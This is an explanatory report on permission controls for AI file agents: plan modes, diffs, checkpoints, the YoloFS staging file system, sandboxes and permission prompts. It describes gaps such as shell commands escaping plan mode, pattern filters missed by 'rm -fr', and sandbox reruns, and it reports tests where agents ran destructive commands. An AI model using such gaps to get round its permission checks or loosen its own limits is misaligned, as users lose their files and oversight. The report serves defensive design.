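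A plan is an easy way to catch a misunderstanding before the agent touches a file. If the user wanted the papers sorted by sender, a line about sorting them by date would show that the agent had the task wrong. The plan won't reveal the problem with the contract, though, because "Delete duplicates" is exactly what the user asked for, and an eight-step plan is too short to list 230 files.

Approving a plan doesn't bind the agent to it. When the user clicks Build, Snowflake's agent receives the plan as part of its context, so it can depart from the plan as it can from any other instruction. Google's *Plan Mode* explains that when Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, selects models automatically, a stronger model writes the plan and a faster one carries it out.

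### What can still run in plan mode

Plan modes differ in how much they block. Gemini CLI permits a short list of tools, mostly for reading, searching or asking the user questions. The agent can write only to its plan files, and it can't run shell commands unless the user adds a rule for them. Snowflake allows read-only shell commands, such as listing a folder.

Grok's plan mode is much looser. xAI's *Plan Mode* (2026) warns that the mode "gates edit tools, not the shell", so a command can still write to a file. The mode also doesn't block edits by subagents, which are agents that the main one starts to do part of the work. If the user has set Grok to approve everything, a renaming script could presumably run while the status line still shows `plan`.

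In Claude Code, the limits on an agent during planning depend on the session. Anthropic says a second model normally reviews shell commands and blocks the ones it rejects. If that review isn't available, the user has to approve any command outside a built-in set of read-only ones. Neither check applies in a terminal session where the user has made the "bypass permissions" mode available. Claude Code doesn't reliably block file edits in such a session either, even though the screen shows that the agent is planning.

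Users also need to know what happens when they approve a plan. In Claude Code's approval prompt, choosing "Yes, and use auto mode" lets the agent begin editing while a second model reviews its actions. Another option has the user approve each edit. If the user started the session with permissions bypassed, the prompt instead offers to skip nearly all further permission requests. Shift+Tab normally switches modes, but at this prompt it approves the plan, so a user could approve it by accident.

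When Google's Gemini CLI runs without a person present, it approves the plan automatically and switches to YOLO mode, which allows later actions without asking. The plan is still useful to the agent, but nobody has reviewed it. xAI's Grok, by contrast, doesn't skip the plan review in its automatic modes.

For the tidy-up, approving the plan and allowing changes to the files should be separate decisions. The user could approve the plan, let the agent prepare a list of renames, and then review the list before deciding whether to allow them.

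### Diffs of individual edits

A diff shows what an edit adds, removes or alters. Removed lines usually appear in red and added lines in green. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the user can keep or undo each edit separately, so they can reject a bad change without losing the rest.

Users can't always tell whether the agent has already made an edit. Microsoft's tutorial *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* says that proposed changes are not saved until the user accepts them. But Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* says that pending edits are already on the disk and that running the program will use them. The second account is more detailed and probably describes the current behaviour. If so, a "pending" edit has already been made, though the user can undo it. Someone who believed the tutorial could close the editor thinking their original file was unchanged.

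VS Code can also show a diff and wait for approval before it saves an edit. Users can require this for sensitive files such as `.env`.

The list of pending edits also omits any changes made outside the agent's supported editing tools. If the agent renamed the 212 scans with a script, none of the renames would appear in the list. Codex has a command that uses Git to find changes instead. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, the diff includes new files that Git isn't tracking yet. It should show most of a script's changes, but only in a project that uses Git.

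Line-by-line diffs suit code and plain text but don't work for most office documents. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that displays changes differently for each format. It shows altered cells and rows in a spreadsheet, altered slides in a presentation, and before-and-after previews of files it can't compare in detail.

They also tested whether such diffs help the agent. Three models attempted 57 file-editing tasks from a benchmark of consulting, banking and legal work, both with and without diffs of their own changes to inspect before submitting. The diffs raised average scores by 2.5, 3.8 and 8.5 points out of 100. With so few tasks, the smaller gains could easily be chance. No people reviewed the work, so the test doesn't show whether people catch more mistakes when they see these diffs.

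When an agent proposes renaming a scanned bill, the diff shows only the old and new names. The user can't tell whether `2025-03-04` is right without seeing the date on the bill, so the preview should show that part of the page beside the new name.

### Working copies and checkpoints

Programmers can already separate an agent's work from their own, for example with a Git worktree, a second working copy of a project that shares the original's version history. The agent edits the copy, and the user brings over the changes they want. Codex offers this, but OpenAI's *Worktrees* notes that it works only for Git projects. In other folders, automated Codex tasks run directly on the files. The household user, who has no version history, would therefore get no separate copy either.

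A worktree also leaves out any files that Git isn't tracking, according to Coder, which makes an agent program called Mux. These usually include passwords and bulky generated files, which projects tell Git to ignore. Leaving them out can keep secrets out of the agent's working folder, but it can also break the work. In *Codex worktrees need a runtime preflight for missing .env files*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports that 3 of 163 tests failed because the new copy had no `.env` file. The user supplied harmless dummy values, which was wiser than copying the real ones. Codex and Mux both let users list ignored files to copy across, but the agent can then read any secrets in those files.

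A command run in a worktree can still change the original project, or anything else the user can change, unless a sandbox prevents it. The worktree and the original project also share a version history, so damage to that history would affect both.

With a checkpoint, the agent changes the real files and the user can return to a saved version afterwards. Claude Code creates a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts. Anthropic says that these checkpoints track only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools. Returning to one won't undo changes made by a shell command, such as a tidy-up done by `python3 tidy.py`, and it usually won't undo a subagent's edits. It also skips files that are links to other files, but Claude Code warns the user about those.

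GitHub's Copilot CLI used to have nearly the opposite problem. As of May 2026, GitHub warned that rewinding reverted every change made in the workspace since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits, and deleted any new files. The user couldn't undo the rewind. Someone who had saved three new scans while the agent was working would have lost them by rewinding to recover the contract.

GitHub has since described a safer rewind, which restores only the files Copilot changed, leaves the user's later edits alone and works outside Git projects. But the same page still includes the old warning, so a user who consults it can't tell which behavior to expect.

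*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent with two kinds of undo. OpenDev saves a file's earlier contents whenever one of its own tools changes the file. This makes quick corrections easy but misses changes made in other ways, so OpenDev also takes a snapshot at each step and stores it in a hidden Git repository in the user's home folder. The repository is outside the project, but a command with the user's full privileges could still delete it.

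### How YoloFS stages changes

Zhong and colleagues argue that extending Git to every file an agent can reach would be slow, because Git has to scan folders to find changes and then store copies. A file system handles each change as it happens. Their file system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the disk on a Linux computer. The agent's commands run inside it and can use files and folders as usual, but YoloFS holds back every change the commands make. This applies to changes made by both built-in tools and scripts, inside or outside the project.

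YoloFS stores the changes in three parts:

- The file store contains every new or altered file under a number instead of a name.
- The path map records what the agent should find at each path it has changed. This can be a numbered file from the store, an original file on the disk, or nothing.
- The journal lists the changes to the path map in order.

YoloFS keeps file contents separate from paths, so it can stage a rename by updating only the path map. Some earlier systems copied the entire file into their staging area when an agent renamed it. YoloFS could stage all 212 household renames without copying any scans.

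Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a folder called `a` that contains three files, `x`, `y` and `z`.

| Step | What the agent does | What YoloFS does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empties `a/x` in order to rewrite it | Creates an empty staged file, number 1, and points `a/x` to it |
| 2 | Writes new text in `a/x` | Puts the text in staged file 1 |
| 3 | Deletes `a/y` | Marks `a/y` as absent |
| 4 | Renames `a/x` to `a/y` | Points `a/y` to staged file 1 and marks `a/x` as absent |
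| 5 | Creates a folder called `c` | Creates an empty staged folder, number 2, and points `c` to it |
| 6 | Moves `a` into `c` and renames it `b` | Points `c/b` to the original folder and marks `a` as absent |

The agent now sees a folder `c/b` with two files: `y`, which contains the new text, and `z`, which it never touched. On the disk, `a` still contains all three files, unchanged.

When the user reviews the work, YoloFS replays the journal and compares the result with the disk. It shows that `a` has become `c/b`, that `x` is gone and that `y` has changed. This leaves out some history, such as the deletion of the old `y` before another file took its name, but it accurately describes what the user would be accepting.

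The same method should reveal that two gas bills get the same new name. The path map would no longer lead to the first bill, so the review would list it as a deletion. The user would see 19 deletions where the agent had reported 18, which is a good reason to take the count from the file system.

After the review, the user can commit the changes, abort the session or leave them staged for later. Aborting discards the staged changes and leaves the original files unchanged. Committing applies the final path map to the disk. If two files have swapped names, YoloFS moves them to temporary names first so that neither overwrites the other. The agent can't commit or abort, because YoloFS rejects those commands from any process running inside it.

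YoloFS lets the agent undo its own changes. After each command, it takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal and shows the agent which files the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned steps, so the user can still inspect them and the agent can go back to them if the reversal was a mistake.

None of this seems to add much delay. In a test based on work on the Linux kernel, committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds. The bigger obstacle for household users is that YoloFS is a research system for Linux and isn't available for Mac or Windows.

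### Can agents catch damage themselves?

Early in 2026, Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would notice harm if it could see what its commands had done. They wrote 11 projects of 10 to 41 lines of code and asked agents to run a routine command in each, such as one that checks the code for errors. Every command also did something destructive, such as deleting source files. In three projects, the destructive code was in a script the agent could read. In five, it was hidden behind a chain of other files, and in the other three, it was in a compiled program without its source code.

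The researchers ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model both times. They also ran three other agents without YoloFS. They didn't tell any of the agents to look for damage.

| Agent | Outcome in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Reversed the damage in 8 and left it staged for the user in 3 |
| Claude Code | Caused the damage in 10 and asked the user first in 1 |
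| Codex | Asked in all 11 to run the command outside its sandbox |
| Copilot CLI | Caused the damage in 10 and asked the user first in 1 |
| Gemini CLI | Caused the damage in 9 and failed to run the command in 2 |

The most informative comparison is between the two Claude Code results, because the model and harness were the same. Even with only 11 tasks, the difference between no reversals and eight is large. Codex's result is harder to score because Codex did stop and ask, but its requests showed the command without its hidden effects, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

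In one of the eight successes, Claude ran a command that was supposed to format some code. YoloFS showed that the command had rewritten two source files and deleted two documents. Claude returned to the earlier snapshot and then read the script to find out why.

The three failures are more relevant to the contract. In one, a script copied the source folder to a new location and deleted the original. Claude saw the deletion but took it for a normal part of the job. In another, an installer replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file, and Claude judged the new contents safe. In the third, Claude accepted a command that reset two settings files because it mistook the changes for the fixes it had asked for.

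Claude was good at spotting effects that didn't fit the task, but if an agent misclassifies a signed contract as a duplicate, deleting it will appear to fit the task. A list of changes would then confirm to the agent that the deletion had worked. Catching that kind of mistake requires someone who knows what the document is.

A program ran the sessions and answered the agents' requests, so the experiment didn't test whether a person would catch the damage. YoloFS prevented damage to the real files in all 11 tasks, but in three of them the outcome would have depended on a user noticing the problem before committing. Problems are also easier to notice in a project of 20 lines than in a list of 230 changes. Models have improved a good deal since the test, so its failure counts are a poor guide to how often current agents would miss such damage.

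### Finding the contract among 230 changes

A staged set of changes contains all the information the user needs to save the contract, but a poor arrangement can make that information hard to find. In an alphabetical list, the deletion of `scan_0088.pdf` would be one row among 230, most of them harmless renames.

The interface should put the 18 deletions first and pair each with the file it supposedly duplicates. The harness can then check some of the pairs itself by comparing checksums. If 14 of the files have the same checksum as a file the user is keeping, they are exact copies, and deleting them loses no content. The agent judged the other four to be duplicates by comparing their meaning, so the user needs to review those four pairs.

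The contract is one of those four. The agent has matched it with an unsigned copy, which has the same text, and proposes to keep that copy. Previews of the first pages would look identical, because the signatures are on page 6. The interface has to find the page where the two documents differ most and show that one:

> **18 deletions**
>
> 14 are exact copies of files you are keeping.
>
> 4 are not exact copies. Check these before you accept:
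>
> `scan_0088.pdf` (the agent would keep `scan_0087.pdf` instead). Page 6 differs most. [Compare]

The renames can follow in a separate group. Checking all 212 would be tedious and mostly pointless, since a wrong date does little harm if the product keeps a record of the old names. The harness could check whether the date in each new name appears in the document's text, then list the exceptions first. It should also list first any files that would end up with the same name. The proposal should mention the ten papers the agent left alone, or the user may assume that the agent dealt with them.

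The user should then be able to accept the renames and 17 deletions but reject the deletion of the contract. VS Code's separate controls for each edit are a good model. In YoloFS, commit and abort apply to the whole session, so the user would probably have to ask the agent to restore the contract before committing the rest.

A proposal can also go out of date before the user accepts it. If the user adds a note to one of the scans in the meantime, accepting the agent's older version could erase the note. Hua and colleagues record which version of a file each change started from, so their system can detect a conflict before it applies anything.

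### Effects that staging can't hold back

Staging doesn't limit what an agent can read. A script that opened the password file and sent its contents to someone would leave no file changes to reject in the review, so YoloFS has separate rules that can block access to particular paths.

Other effects happen outside the file system. Microsoft warns that VS Code's checkpoints don't reverse network requests or changes to external services, and discarding staged files doesn't either. If the agent emails the landlord to ask about an undated letter, discarding the 230 proposed changes won't unsend the email. A product that promises "Nothing happens until you accept" should either hold back such actions too or make a narrower promise, such as "Your files stay as they are until you accept".

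The review can also fail. A tired user may scroll past all 230 changes and click Accept, which loses the contract as surely as if the agent had deleted it directly. Putting four doubtful deletions at the top makes this less likely, but some people will skip even a short list. When the user accepts a deletion, the product should therefore move the file to a holding area that the agent can't reach and keep it there for about a month. The 18 scans would take up very little space, and the user may not look for the contract until they need it.

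## Deciding which changes need permission

A product that can stage every change has little need to stop an agent before each rename. Most products can't do that for an ordinary folder, so they let some actions change the real files immediately and make others wait for the user's approval. They usually do this with a permission mode, a session-wide setting that determines which kinds of action run without asking.

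### What current products allow at the start

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code. Manual mode asks before most edits and shell commands, while "accept edits" lets the agent change files in the project without asking. Plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. "Don't ask" blocks any action that would otherwise require asking the user, and "bypass permissions" runs almost everything.

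In 2026, Anthropic changed the starting mode for most terminal and VS Code sessions from Manual to auto. The table shows both modes and the default behavior of four other products.

| Product | Reads | Edits inside the project | Edits outside it | Shell commands | Sandbox at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Run, but the first read outside the project asks | Run, except for protected files | A second model decides | Read-only ones run; a second model decides on most others | Off |
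| Claude Code, Manual mode | Run inside the project, ask outside | Ask | Ask | Read-only ones run; others ask | Off |
| Codex | Run inside the project, ask outside | Run | Ask | Run in the sandbox; ask to leave it | On |
| Gemini CLI | Run inside the project, blocked outside | Ask | Blocked | Ask | Off |
| Cursor | Run | Run | Run | Run in the sandbox; ask to leave it | On |
| Copilot in VS Code | Run inside the project, blocked outside | Ask | Blocked | Depends on 122 default rules | Off |

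The Claude Code rows reflect its documentation in November 2026. Most of the Codex row comes from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June. Most of the Gemini CLI row comes from Google's *Policy engine* as of August and *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. The Cursor and Copilot rows come from Zhong and colleagues, as do the cells on what Codex may read outside the project and what Gemini CLI may read or edit there. They consulted the products' documentation in March and April, so these entries are the most likely to be out of date.

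The Copilot entry for edits also conflicts with Microsoft's review guide, which describes Copilot writing edits to disk before the user chooses to keep or undo them. In Cursor's row, the sandbox restricts shell commands, but the built-in tools can edit files anywhere. An agent that couldn't delete the password file from the shell could apparently still delete it with Cursor's delete tool.

For Codex, OpenAI recommends the settings in the table if the folder has a version history. For a folder without one, such as Scans, it recommends a read-only mode in which every edit needs approval. This is sensible because it gives the agent more freedom where the user has a better chance of getting files back.

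Individual users can no longer use Gemini CLI with a Google subscription or free account after 18 June, as Google announced in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026), but organisations with a licence and people with paid API keys kept access. The settings screen in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows Antigravity CLI with its sandbox off, access outside the workspace off and tools set to "request-review".

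Claude Code and Codex also restrict changes to a few files inside the project. Codex makes the version history and its own settings folder read-only. Claude Code protects a longer list of files, including shell startup files, whose commands run whenever the user opens a terminal. An agent that could edit these files might loosen its own limits or plant a command that later runs outside those limits. Neither list includes documents such as signed contracts.

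### Labels that mislead

In Claude Code, "accept edits" lets the agent delete files and folders inside the project with `rm` and `rmdir` without asking, although the name suggests permission only to change what files contain. In the household tidy-up, the agent could delete the contract and the 17 genuine duplicates while the screen displayed only "accept edits on". An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation made this easy to miss, because its summary table listed four harmless-looking commands followed by "etc." and the deletion commands appeared only in a later paragraph.

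Google uses a similar name for a stricter mode. According to Google's *Core concepts*, auto-edit in Gemini CLI applies file modifications automatically but still asks before any shell command. Someone who moved from Gemini CLI to Claude Code and picked the mode with the familiar name would no longer be asked before the agent runs `rm`.

Claude Code's "don't ask" mode has a confusing name because in most software those words give permission. When a user answers a request with "Yes, and don't ask again", later actions of that kind go ahead. The mode instead refuses actions that would need approval, unless a rule already allows them. Codex's `never` approval policy also stops the requests, but it lets the agent do anything the sandbox permits.

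The word "auto" also has two meanings. In Claude Code, it means that a second model reviews actions. In Codex's "Auto" preset, the agent works freely inside a sandbox and asks the user before leaving it, without a second model as reviewer. Codex's old `--full-auto` option had the same settings, although its name suggests an agent with no limits.

A label can also show the wrong mode for a session. Claude Code users can use a phone to follow a session running on their computer. As Anthropic described this feature earlier in 2026, the session never sends the "bypass permissions" label to the phone. If the user switched to that mode at the computer, the phone would keep showing the previous one, perhaps "Manual", while the agent ran nearly everything without asking.

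A mode's name should describe the most damaging thing it allows. "Edit, rename and delete files in Scans without asking" is long for a button, but it would fit beside the mode indicator.

### Three places to put the check

In every mode, the harness needs a way to tell which actions may run and which must wait. It can check the tool, the text of a command, or the path the action affects.

The simplest permission check is based on which tool the agent uses. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a system that sorts tools into those that read, write and delete, and lets administrators set each to always allow, always ask or always deny. This works well for tools with one purpose, but the shell doesn't fit any of the categories because one command can read, write and delete. The gap between the file tools and the shell contributed to 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

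Most harnesses therefore compare the text of each shell command with a list of patterns. The open-source agent OpenCode comes with 10 default rules and Claude Code with about 150, while Copilot's 122 rules take up 5,600 lines of code. Even so, in 52 of the reports, a filter was wrong about what a command would do.

Such a filter has to cover every way of writing the same action. To block deletion, it must match `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many others. An example rule in Google's documentation blocks any command that starts with `rm -rf`. The rule wouldn't match `rm -fr`, which performs the same deletion, so Gemini CLI would fall back on its default, which is to ask.

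The opposite problem is harder to fix, because the same text can have different effects. Suppose the agent moves the 18 supposed duplicates into a folder called Old and stores the folder's location in a variable, also called `OLD`. To empty the folder, it runs this command:

`rm -rf "$OLD"/*`

The command deletes the 18 files if the variable contains the right location. If the variable is empty, perhaps because the agent set it in an earlier command and the value didn't carry over, the shell expands the target to `/*` and the command tries to delete everything on the disk. A filter that checks only the command's text can't distinguish these cases. Claude Code flags this pattern, and Anthropic recommends writing `"${OLD:?}"/*`, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty.

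Small mistakes in commands have caused data loss. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` and instead deleted the user's home folder, because the shell treats a bare tilde as shorthand for that folder. Another command, with misplaced quotation marks, wiped an entire drive.

A command's text is even less informative when it runs a script, because an agent can edit the script between runs. `python3 tidy.py` might rename files the first time and delete them the second. Redirection, which sends a command's output into a file, can make a harmless-looking `cat` overwrite a file. Gemini CLI prompts the user whenever it detects redirection, unless the matching rule specifically permits it. This check is useful, but it covers only redirection.

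A check on the path avoids these problems because it happens later, when the operating system receives a request to delete a particular file. That request arrives whether the agent uses `rm`, a Python script or a file tool, so the check covers all three without interpreting the command. But it can't determine whether the deletion is a good idea. The contract and the duplicate gas bills are in the same folder, and the operating system has no basis for treating them differently.

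### What sandboxes block and what they leave exposed

Sandboxes are the most common way to check paths. Codex turns its sandbox on by default. A command can change files in the project and in temporary folders, but not elsewhere, and it can't use the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the same limits apply to any program the command starts.

These limits also stop legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues attribute 41 reports partly to sandboxes that didn't suit the task, including some that blocked software tests, builds or access to the graphics processor. According to the UT Austin slides for students, installing software fails while Codex's network access is off.

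When a command fails in the sandbox, many products offer to run it again outside. The command then gets access to everything the user can reach, even if it needed only one more folder, and repeated offers encourage people to turn the sandbox off. If an existing rule allows the command, Claude Code can rerun it outside the sandbox without a permission request, unless the user has turned on strict sandbox mode. Google's Gemini CLI has a better design. Its "sandbox expansion" request lists the extra folders or network access the command needs, and approving it grants that access for that run only.

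A sandbox offers little protection inside its boundary. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can still delete the working directory, which in the household example means all 240 papers. Some sandboxes also allow a lot outside the project. Gemini CLI's default sandbox profile on a Mac confines writing to the project but permits broad reading and network access, so a malicious script could read the password file and send it to a stranger without breaking the sandbox's rules. Codex's default sandbox would at least block the script from sending it.

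Sandboxes are also hard to adjust during a task. Docker and Bubblewrap, two common sandboxing tools, fix what a command can access at the moment it starts. Landlock, a Linux feature that Codex and Cursor have used, lets a running program tighten its limits but not loosen them. If the agent later needs another folder, the harness has to restart the command.

### Rules for each path

YoloFS, the experimental file system that stages changes, also lets the user set rules for individual files and folders. It has five settings:

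| Setting | When the agent reads | When the agent writes | A possible use in the household example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Runs | Runs | The Scans folder |
| Write-ask | Runs | Asks | A spreadsheet of household bills |
| Read-only | Runs | Refuses | Last year's filed tax return |
| Ask | Asks | Asks | Email |
| Deny | Refuses | Refuses | The password file |

Writing includes creating, renaming and deleting. YoloFS still stages any write it allows, so "Runs" doesn't mean that the real file changes at once.

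A file takes its setting from the nearest folder above it that has one. If the user sets the home folder to "ask", Scans to "allow" and Scans/Medical to "deny", the agent can access a new gas bill in Scans but not a new hospital letter in Medical. The user doesn't have to list either file.

Codex has a similar system in beta. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that set each path to read, write or deny, with more specific paths overriding broader ones. Paths have no "ask" setting. If any loaded configuration file contains Codex's older sandbox setting, Codex normally uses that setting and ignores the profile. An existing user could therefore write a rule that denies access to `.env` files, see it in the settings and get no protection from it.

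Conflicts between broad and narrow rules can also confuse users. In the Google forum thread *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission*, xfox reported that an agent with access to a whole workspace read `.env` without asking, even though xfox had set that file to "ask". Someone replied that the agent had asked every time in Google's tests. One unreproduced report doesn't establish a bug, but designers should test this case because someone who writes a narrow rule has usually thought about that file in particular.

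YoloFS asks the user for permission only when the agent tries to use a file. Suppose the script that renames the scans also tries to open an email. YoloFS pauses the script and shows the user the email's path, the kind of access and the name of the program. If the user allows the access, the script continues. If the user refuses or doesn't answer within a time limit, YoloFS blocks it. The user can make the answer permanent, but the agent can't answer requests or change the rules.

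It is better to ask while a command is running than before it starts, when the user would have to guess what `python3 tidy.py` might do. YoloFS raises no requests as long as the script stays within Scans, and it prompts the user about the password file only if the script tries to open it.

Asking during a command has drawbacks too. A refusal can make a script fail halfway, which would leave the user's files partly changed if YoloFS didn't stage the changes. A script that searches many folders could trigger many requests. YoloFS also doesn't ask before the agent lists file names, so a name like `Divorce settlement draft.pdf` could reach the model without a request unless the user has set its folder to "deny".

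### How often the products ask

Zhong and colleagues tested whether rules on paths lead to fewer requests. They gave agents 112 small tasks, each with one operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Some files were inside the project, some were outside it, and others were reached through a link. They ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, and three other agents without it.

They counted an interaction whenever the agent couldn't continue until the user did something. The table gives the average number per task.

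| Agent | Inside the project | Outside it | Through a link | All tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 99% |
| Codex | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% |
| Claude Code | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 98% |
| Copilot CLI | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 96% |
| Gemini CLI | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 75% |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's permission requests by more than half without lowering its success rate. Most of the reduction came from tasks inside the project, where YoloFS could stage changes instead of asking about them. Gemini CLI asked for permission most often and still failed a quarter of the tasks, mainly because its built-in policy blocked access to files outside the project.

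Codex asked for permission no more often than Claude Code with YoloFS, so an ordinary sandbox can reduce requests just as much. However, YoloFS asks the user about a path, while Codex asks about a command, and the longest command it wrote for these one-step tasks was 330 characters. Codex also changes files inside the project directly, whereas YoloFS keeps the old versions until the user has reviewed the work.

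The count leaves out that final review because it happens after the agent has finished. The review could easily take the household user longer than answering a few requests. YoloFS's low figure therefore shows that it interrupts the user less often, though it may not reduce their total work.

A script, not a person, answered every request in the test by choosing "allow", and "don't ask again" where the product offered it. The counts therefore represent a user who agrees to everything at the first opportunity, and a more careful person would see more requests. The counts also don't measure whether anyone would have noticed a harmful request.

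The tasks also differ from ordinary use because the researchers told the agents to use shell commands, so the results don't show how each product treats its own file tools. The researchers tested versions from early 2026, before auto mode became Claude Code's default. The comparison is good evidence that the position of the check affects how often a product interrupts, but it doesn't reliably show how many requests a user would see today.

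### Run, stage, ask or never

A designer can sort an agent's actions into four groups: those that should run immediately, those that should run with their changes staged, those that should wait for the user's permission, and those the agent should never be able to take. An action's group depends on whether the system can reverse it, how far its effects reach, and how well it fits the task.

These questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

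1. **Could the task plausibly need this action?** If not, choose "never". Tidying scans doesn't require the password file. Almost no task requires the agent to change its own permissions or delete the recovery copies.
2. **Can the system reverse all of its effects without the agent's help?** If so, choose "stage". This covers renames, edits and deletions within the chosen folder.
3. **If it can't be reversed, has the user already agreed to it?** If so, choose "run". By choosing Scans and asking for names based on dates, the user has agreed to let the agent read the scans.
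4. **Is the action irreversible and new to the user?** Choose "ask", and let the answer cover only that action.

For the tidy-up, the results would look like this:

| Action | Can the system reverse it? | Reach | Fit with the task | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a scan | No | The chosen folder and the AI provider | Necessary | Run |
| Rename 212 scans | Yes, if staged | The chosen folder | Requested | Stage |
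| Delete 18 scans | Yes, if staged | The chosen folder | Requested | Stage |
| Open an email to date a letter | No | Outside the folder and the AI provider | Helpful | Ask |
| Email the landlord about a letter | No | Another person | Doubtful | Ask |
| Open the password file | No | Every account listed in it | None | Never |

The system should apply these decisions to effects on files, whichever tool or command produces them. Otherwise the agent could avoid "stage" by putting the deletions in a script. The system should also treat overwriting an existing file as seriously as deleting it. GitLab's three categories put both creating and modifying under "write", so a rule that restricts deletions more than writes could still let an agent replace a document with an empty one.

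Many products can't stage changes to ordinary folders. In that case, the harness can copy each file to a place the agent can't reach before changing it, which makes it reasonable to let the renames run. If it can't copy the files either, it should ask once about the whole list of deletions before deleting anything. A household user can get much the same protection today by duplicating the Scans folder and giving the agent access only to the duplicate.

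Fit with the task is the hardest of the three to judge automatically. Deleting the contract would seem to fit, so a good fit should never be enough to allow an irreversible deletion. Poor fit is more useful as a warning. If an agent assigned to rename scans tries to open a browser's saved logins, the system can refuse without knowing why the agent tried.

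## Writing a permission request that people can judge

When a product does stop to ask, the user needs enough information to answer. A product might instead begin with a notice like this invented one:

> To complete your tasks, the agent may access, change or delete files on this device. AI can make mistakes. If you select Continue, you accept responsibility for reviewing its actions.

This reads like a legal notice. It is general enough to cover anything the agent might do, and it appears before the agent has picked any files to delete. It mainly serves to record that the user agreed. The company may need that record, but it doesn't protect the signed contract.

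People can judge a permission request when it names the file and the effect, such as "Delete `scan_0088.pdf`, a six-page contract?" A useful test is whether a sensible person could refuse because of something on the screen. Someone who wants their papers tidied has an obvious reason to refuse to delete a contract, but no reason to refuse a notice they must accept to use the product.

A permission request that looks like a legal notice may make people less careful. *Trained to accept?* reports a 2010 field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool were shown different versions of a consent dialog. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made them less likely to consent. The researchers think people had learned to click through licence agreements and did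 the same with anything similar. That explanation is plausible, but consent rates alone can't show what people were thinking.

### What people noticed on phones and in browsers

Most of the research on permission requests and warnings predates AI agents. In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions just before installation, and users could either accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users online and interviewed 25 others in person.

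In the survey, 17.5% of people said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install an app. Four looked at the permissions, and ten didn't know the list existed. Two of those ten realised they were agreeing to something, but took it for legal terms and had never read it.

Survey respondents also answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The marking was strict, and 53% of the answers included at least one correct choice. Many of the errors seem to come from the large category headings. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let an app charge their credit card. Only 30 correctly said it let the app make calls.

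People also found it hard to work out what an app couldn't do. Of 21 interviewees whose chosen app had no permission to send text messages, 11 believed it could send them. An agent's request should therefore include the limit along with the permission, for example "It can't open your other emails".

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, and found that some kinds worked much better than others. The table shows how often people clicked past each kind.

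| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be an imitation that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The study doesn't fully explain the large gap in the last row. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Firefox's warning also included a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted".

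People clicked "Help me understand", which opened an additional explanation, on only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings. Chrome stated the specific problem in the main text, and people's responses varied with the problem. They clicked past 57% of warnings about an expired certificate, the file a site uses to prove its identity, but 82% of warnings about a certificate from an untrusted issuer. Firefox left the specific problem to a second dialog, where between 78% and 88% of people went ahead whatever the problem was. A detail that should affect the user's answer probably belongs in the main text, not behind a link.

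Extra clicks didn't seem to deter people. Chrome required two clicks to get past a warning about malicious software and Firefox only one, yet Chrome's users went ahead more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as they have to. They didn't design the study to test this, but the finding is a reason to doubt that Apple's series of confirmations for Full Disk Access will change many people's decisions.

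Agent requests are more like Chrome's identity warnings than like warnings about malware. Nearly all the malware warnings were correct, and people could usually go to another site. Identity warnings often appeared because a harmless site was set up incorrectly. Most agent requests also concern harmless actions, and refusing one delays work the user wants done.

### How repetition weakens a request

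Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something after seeing it many times. Chrome users clicked past the most common identity warning more often and more quickly than the rarer ones. This fits habituation, although the common warning may also have been a false alarm more often. In the Android interviews, three people said they used to look at permissions but had stopped.

Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) reviewed earlier research in *How to Ask For Permission* and concluded that people pay less attention to each successive warning, and that this inattention carries over to similar-looking warnings. Their slides for the paper mention a 2010 study in which 95% of participants consented to fake Windows permission dialogs.

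Current agents give people many chances to form the same habit. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June. Four of them, including Codex and Claude Cowork, at least sometimes relied on frequent requests to the user. If 40 harmless requests and one permanent deletion appear in the same box with the same "Allow" button, the user will probably treat the deletion like the other 40. The product should reserve a distinct design for serious requests and not show most of the harmless ones.

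### When a request isn't necessary

*How to Ask For Permission* offers a procedure for deciding how a phone should grant each permission:

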